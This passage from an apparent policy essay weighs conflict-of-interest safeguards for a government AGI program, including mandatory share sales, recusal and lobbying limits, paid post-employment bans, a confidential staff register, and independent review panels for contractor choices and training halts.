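| Public register of jobs, holdings and recusals | None directly, but it exposes shares and job moves | Unspoken hopes | Help for foreign spies |
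| Review by people outside the program | Any route that leads to a poorly justified decision | Opinions that the reviewers share | Delay, and more people who know secrets |

Selling shares is the least burdensome of these measures for the program, and most officials can already defer the tax on the sale. The program should require the sale before the first day of work, so that nobody keeps such shares for months in office, as Emil Michael did. Some candidates with large private holdings would turn down the job, but the program could still hire them as advisers on narrow technical questions.

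The four-year limits come from a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Obadal while he awaited Senate confirmation. Warren asked him to stay out of matters involving his former employers for four years. She also asked him not to lobby the Pentagon or take pay from any company the Army dealt with for four years after leaving office. The lobbying limit included "shadow" lobbying, which means helping others lobby.

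Senior officials have accepted parts of this. Former defense secretary Lloyd Austin agreed to recuse himself from matters involving Raytheon for four years, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, promised not to work for major defense contractors after leaving government. But people near the end of their careers give up less than a 30-year-old engineer would. ChatGPT is only four years old, so an engineer who spent four years away from the leading companies would return to a very different field.

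Warren also asked Obadal to recuse himself from procurement policies that would affect his former employers. That would close much of the legal gap for general decisions, but in an AGI program almost every policy would affect every lab, so a former OpenAI researcher who followed this rule would have little left to do. It would make more sense to apply the rule to the director and the people who choose contractors, and let other lab veterans test models under supervision.

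The pay ban addresses the hope of a future job, which selling shares does not. Its cost is also the easiest to reduce, because the state could pay people while they wait. Paying 50 key staff $600,000 a year for two years after they left the program would cost $60 million. That is 0.006 percent of the $1 trillion cost projected in Forethought's international proposal for the largest training run by the end of the decade. Even if the run cost a hundredth as much, the payments would equal only 0.6 percent of its cost.

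Voters might dislike paying people so much to stay away from AI companies, and the country would lose two years of their work there. During the ban, people could still teach, advise allied governments or work on safety at a university. A two-year paid ban would probably deter fewer good candidates than a four-year unpaid ban, though nobody has tested either on AI engineers.

A public register would help researchers repeat the patent study for AI testers. If the program were secret, though, foreign intelligence services could also use the list of names and former employers to decide whom to approach. The program could give the full register to congressional committees and an inspector general, and publish only totals, such as how many evaluators had come from each lab. Those totals would be enough to show that three out of four evaluators had worked for the winning lab.

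Of these safeguards, only outside review could catch bias caused by a shared outlook, because reviewers examine the decision and don't have to guess the official's motive. A second panel, without lab veterans, could score the same evidence before learning what the first panel had decided. If the panels disagreed, the program would have to explain its choice in writing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model. A lab could use these protections against a hostile government as well as against officials friendly with a rival.

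A second panel would delay the choice of a contractor by weeks, which would probably be acceptable. But it would be too slow when someone has to stop a dangerous training run within hours. In that case, the program could let any of several people order a halt and have outsiders review any decision to resume.

The harder problem is finding reviewers who understand frontier models, can get security clearances and don't want to work for a lab. Forethought's 2024 paper suggests a way to keep more such people outside the program. The central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share slightly less advanced models with several companies to adapt and sell. Those companies would employ engineers who could spot a bad decision, although they would also have their own reasons to complain.

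The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could review decisions from inside the government, since it already tests frontier models. But it would need staff who could displease the labs without hurting their own career prospects, and one of its former senior advisers, Paul Christiano, joined OpenAI's board in September.
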